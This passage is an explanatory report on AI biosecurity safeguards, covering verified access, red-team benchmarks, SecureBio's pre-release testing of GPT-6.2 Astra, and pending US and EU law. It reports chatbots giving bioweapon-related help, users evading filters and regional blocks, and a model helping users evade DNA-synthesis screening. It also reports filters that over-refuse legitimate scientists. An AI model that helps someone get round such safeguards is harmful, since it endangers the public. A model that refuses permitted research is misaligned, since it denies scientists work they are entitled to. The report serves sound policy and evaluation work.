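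OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Its executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

Verification could relieve that pressure. Wybitul pointed out that a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. A researcher who would have been refused can then prove who they are and continue, and nothing changes for anyone else. This is a good argument as long as the company doesn't start refusing more questions because it can now offer verification.

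Wybitul also considered an extreme case in which every question about pathogens required verification, and estimated that this would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure covers queries from all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the requirement could still affect nearly all of a working virologist's queries.

Some researchers may not be able to get verified, because certificates that are common in one country may not exist in another. Wybitul suggested that companies approve applicants without them by hand in the meantime. Governments can narrow access further. After export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the US government had approved it. A virologist outside the US with equally good credentials could still have been left out.

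### What a credential can prove

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge in their recommendations that checking someone's identity and employment can confirm that they are a scientist, but not what they intend to do. They also list shared credentials, faked identities and uneven oversight between institutions as unsolved problems, and conclude that verified access needs more work before companies can rely on it.

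Anthropic ran into the problem of judging users' intent in an investigation it published in September 2026. Over 30 days, it found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern, the television station KEYT reported. In five case studies, users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked a request from one of them for help with a grant proposal to make a virus more transmissible and more dangerous, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

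The people in these cases were "working scientists", and Anthropic said it did not assert that they intended harm. Engadget's article quotes that statement under a less cautious headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Even with access to the conversations, which contain far more information than an application form, Anthropic could not tell whether the work was a weapons project or legitimate but dangerous research.

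The cases show that a scientific career is weak evidence of safe intentions. This matters because expert troubleshooting probably helps people with some training the most, and they are also the most likely to pass a check. The cases don't show that verification fails, since a location check might have excluded the users who were hiding their locations.

Supporters of tiered access can reply that the company doesn't need to know each user's intentions. A verified user has given a real name and an employer, which discourages misuse and gives investigators somewhere to start. An institution that could lose its access has a reason to watch its staff. If the company refuses first-tier requests from everyone, a dishonest scientist who passes verification gains only second-tier help.

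The last of these is the strongest because it works even when the check has failed. The others depend on someone noticing a problem. OpenAI's 24-hour rule, for instance, helps only once the customer suspects something, and a researcher who asks ordinary-looking questions within an approved project may never arouse suspicion.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls work only if users reach the model through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment, where the developer cannot filter requests, verify users or withdraw access.

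The best open-weight model in BioTIER refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio recommends tiered access, but it estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and concluded that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive alternatives are freely available.

The four-month gap measures general capability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. BioTIER also doesn't show whether the permissive models' answers are any good. A model that answers everything may get much of it wrong, so closed models could be the more dangerous ones for as long as they stay ahead. In that case, tiered access gives defenders time they can use if they get the better models first, which is the aim of OpenAI's biodefence programme. But four months is very little time to develop a vaccine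 or set up a system for detecting outbreaks.

Marshall and colleagues' proposal to remove the first tier from training data would do more, because it could protect a model that its developer no longer controls. The data has to be removed before training. Wybitul noted that methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often only hide it.

Removal can't reproduce the second tier, though, because the developer of an open-weight model has to include dual-use knowledge for all users or leave it out for all of them. A company that runs its own model can give dual-use help to a verified virologist and withhold it from everyone else. Even for the first tier, removal would protect the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model did it.

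## Whether safeguards should be left to companies or required by law

Filters, user checks and the removal of training data all share a weakness, because a person refused by one company can try another with looser rules. Hendrycks thought companies could regulate themselves and gave them until October 2025 to have good safeguards. Inglesby wanted a law requiring new models to be evaluated to make sure they could not lead to a pandemic. He objected that voluntary action leaves the public with "no insights into what's happening".

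Both accepted that some companies might not act on their own, so the disagreement is mostly about what companies do when nobody can compel them. The best evidence on that is how companies have acted since April 2025.

### How the companies responded to the test

The authors sent their results to the major AI developers months before publishing them. Chow reported four quite different responses.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 that acknowledged the paper. It is the only one of the four with a documented link between the VCT and a plan for safeguards, and the plan was loose. xAI wrote that it would "potentially utilize" measures such as training Grok to decline harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

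OpenAI told TIME that it had released its newest models, o3 and o4-mini, with new protections against biological misuse. Testers had spent a thousand hours trying to get dangerous answers, and OpenAI's system had flagged and blocked 98.7% of the unsafe biology conversations. OpenAI did not say that the VCT had prompted any of these measures.

That figure means about 13 in 1,000 unsafe conversations got through. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps setting off its filter. But unless the company also watches for repeated attempts, a blocking rate measured per conversation is weak evidence that it would stop a persistent user.

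Anthropic had begun to include VCT scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, but proposed no specific protections in response. It kept using the test. *SecureBio*, an entry in an online index, lists VCT among the evaluations of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Google declined to comment.

### The October 2025 deadline

Hendrycks did not define "good safeguards". If companies only needed to have protections aimed at dangerous biology by October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI met the deadline. If the protections also had to work reliably, Anthropic has the strongest claim to have met it and Google the weakest. Most of the evidence on reliability dates from 2026, so it is an imperfect guide to what a user could have obtained at the deadline.

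In May 2025, within a month of the TIME article, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that included classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was. There is no sign that the VCT's publication caused the decision.

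In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that some successors to o3 would probably reach the "High" biological risk level in the company's own framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was increasing its safety testing in preparation. In July the company began treating its ChatGPT agent as High, which requires extra safeguards, and in August it did the same for GPT-5.

Those safeguards let problematic answers through, and OpenAI employees kept discovering them after GPT-5's release, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons, and some received instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, which the law did not require it to do. Despite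 these incidents, it lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, around the time Hendrycks's six-month deadline passed. The Journal published its findings on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), so the public learned of the problem about nine months after the deadline.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework already set levels of dangerous capability, including for biological weapons, at which the company considers stronger protections. But its Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in 2026, and the filter that made it refuse more often seems to have been added only by July.

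xAI finished its framework in August 2025 and described filters for biological and chemical weapons topics. A year later its safeguards were moving in the wrong direction. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the dangerous BioTIER prompts in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later, which SecureBio attributed to changes in the filters around the model. A company that sets its own rules can also relax them, and in this case outsiders knew only because SecureBio had started to repeat its tests.

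A second press investigation, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discussed how to obtain, make or spread dangerous biological agents. Scientists supplied the conversations, and the newspaper showed them to seven experts. One expert found some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

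The three companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for anyone to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had judged some of the material harmless and publicly available, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text was different from what a person would need to act, and that, to be cautious, the company accepted that its models would refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI, which the Times is suing over copyright, said it regularly checked for ways around its safeguards.

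The conversations are good evidence that filters failed, but only weak evidence of what a novice could do, because most of the people asking were experts who knew what to ask and could recognise a useful answer. Readers also can't tell who is right about the replies, since the companies judged their own models' answers and the Times withheld the details for safety. This partly supports Inglesby's complaint about public insight, regardless of how great the danger is.

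### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release

The Virology Capabilities Test calls for better assessment of AI models before launch, and SecureBio, which helped create the test, now does some of that work. Its examination of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually well documented.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivered preliminary findings |
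| November 6 | OpenAI supplied updated versions, close to the ones it would launch |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI released the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio published a summary and the technical report |

SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different layers of protection. One version had all the safeguards that the public version would have. Another lacked OpenAI's biological classifiers, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. A third had neither the classifiers nor the training to refuse.

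Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one benchmark measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade that screening. Earlier OpenAI models refused every such request even with the classifiers off, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio thought could still teach a user something transferable. The version without any safeguards scored 69.8% on the benchmark, so the model had a real ability to help with the requests it failed to refuse.

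After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request with the classifiers off. The classifiers blocked all of these requests throughout testing, so the public would not have been exposed in ordinary use. But a determined user might get past a classifier, and OpenAI may switch classifiers off for vetted researchers. The model's own refusals are then the only protection, so tiered access depends on them more than public access does.

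Voluntary testing therefore worked here. An outside group found a serious gap and the developer closed it, all within 22 days. That was longer than SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April, when SecureBio had the model for one week. OpenAI has shown elsewhere that it will sometimes act on a bad result at real cost. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company called off the release after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Biology was not the reported reason.

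The GPT-6.2 Astra case does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had disagreed with SecureBio, which could not delay the launch or insist on a correction. OpenAI alone had decided how to respond to SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which found that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts when the best models refused over 90%. The Astra case also provides no evidence about developers that never invite an outside tester. SecureBio measured Astra's correction on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, so a perfect score there does not prove that the model would refuse related requests in another form.

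Other testers work under confidentiality terms that limit what they can tell the public. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The New York Times that a chatbot he tested for an AI company in the summer of 2025 produced a detailed plan for a biological attack, including steps he had not thought to ask about. The company added some protections, which Relman considered inadequate, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. SecureBio's published report and Relman's test both came from voluntary arrangements, and the developer's terms accounted for much of the difference in what the public learned.

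In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott raised another limitation of testing just before launch. They argued that developers had put great effort into measuring danger without having adequate protections ready, and that safety work "should not wait until the threat is proven". They also complained that some company thresholds had risen so high that a real virologist capable of serious harm would not count as concerning enough. OpenAI could respond to SecureBio within days because it already had classifiers and its previous models could already refuse harmful requests. A developer starting from nothing would need months. An evaluation requirement would help most if a company expected to fail the evaluation and built safeguards early.

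### What the law requires

Of the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to what Inglesby asked for. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons among those risks and says developers should evaluate a model in particular before first putting it on the market. The Act falls short of Inglesby's demand by letting developers run the tests themselves.

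California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company decides what the framework requires. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

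No US federal law requires developers to test models for biological risk before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to do such testing, and biosecurity is one of its main subjects, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would put such agreements into law but keep them voluntary.

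President Trump's executive order on AI security, also from June, created another voluntary scheme. A developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The scheme focuses on cyber capabilities, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump may have had little choice about making the scheme voluntary. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing national security statutes offer no obvious basis for compelling companies to submit their models.

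Congress would have to create a mandate, and several proposals are pending.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Duty to test for biological danger before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, though the developer may do the testing | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, only disclosure and compliance with the developer's own framework | No |
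| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, similar disclosure duties | No |
| June 2026 executive order | In force | No, voluntary and focused on cyber risks | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees in July | No, but continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | No text published | Under negotiation | Yes |
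| Cantwell's framework | Principles only | Continuous testing by government and outside groups | Not specified |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the federal proposals. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how the bill's requirements increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release. Developers that also have over $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need an annual independent audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a government-licensed outside verifier with access to their unredacted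 records.

The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as anticipated benefits outweighing the risk. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. This is much stronger than disclosure, but it differs from Inglesby's proposal because the verifier would assess the company continuously and would not have to clear each new model before its public release.

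Under the bill, help with a biological weapon counts only if it was "not otherwise publicly available", and companies have described their chatbots' worst answers as "publicly available". Troubleshooting advice of the kind the VCT measures would be more likely to qualify, because the test excludes every question that non-experts could answer with a web search. The bill's computing threshold depends on how a developer trained a model rather than on what the model can do, so a small model that was good at virology could fall outside the bill entirely.

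It's also unclear whether the bill would have made OpenAI report the users who asked about weapons. The bill defines a critical safety incident as theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. A dangerous answer that led to no harm doesn't qualify, though a large developer would have to report catastrophic risks arising from its models. California's definition of an incident is similar.

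In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. Cruz has said biological threats are one of the bill's subjects, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks. In October she released a separate framework that would have a federal agency set standards and make testing compulsory. An aide suggested that tests for biological weapons might need the government's national security expertise (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

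Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. The House and Senate bills would override state laws, so a weak federal compromise could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. Inglesby was still making much the same case that month, telling Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

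### The case against a mandate

Opponents of compulsory evaluations can fairly object that no existing test can certify Inglesby's standard, that a model will not produce "pandemic-level outcomes". A VCT score measures advice. Laboratory trials come closer to measuring harm, but they take months and have produced very uncertain results. A regulator with a fixed cutoff could block a useful model for scoring too high on a benchmark, or approve a dangerous one that happened to score low.

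A law that penalised companies for dangerous answers but not unhelpful ones would also push them towards refusing too much. This can quickly shut out legitimate scientists, as happened with Anthropic's biology filters even without a mandate.

Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that stronger safeguards on chatbots probably won't prevent biological threats, because chatbots are not the pivotal AI tools for designing biological molecules. Kaelber would put most of the effort into the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. This argument is persuasive about designing something new, but less persuasive about the problem the VCT raises, which is help with practical work on existing viruses, where a chatbot is the obvious tool.

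It is also unclear who would do the evaluating. The New York Times reported that several leading biosecurity experts left the US executive branch in 2025 and had not been replaced, and that budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half. A White House official replied that staff at several agencies were still working on biosecurity. Private evaluators could do the work, but SecureBio already sells its tests to the companies whose models it examines, and a mandate would enlarge that market. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently anticipated this conflict of interest, since the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the industry.

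These objections are strongest against a pass mark set in law. They are much weaker against a requirement that companies let an outsider test each major model and that they publish the outsider's findings. OpenAI did both for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the outside assessment was finished four days before the launch.
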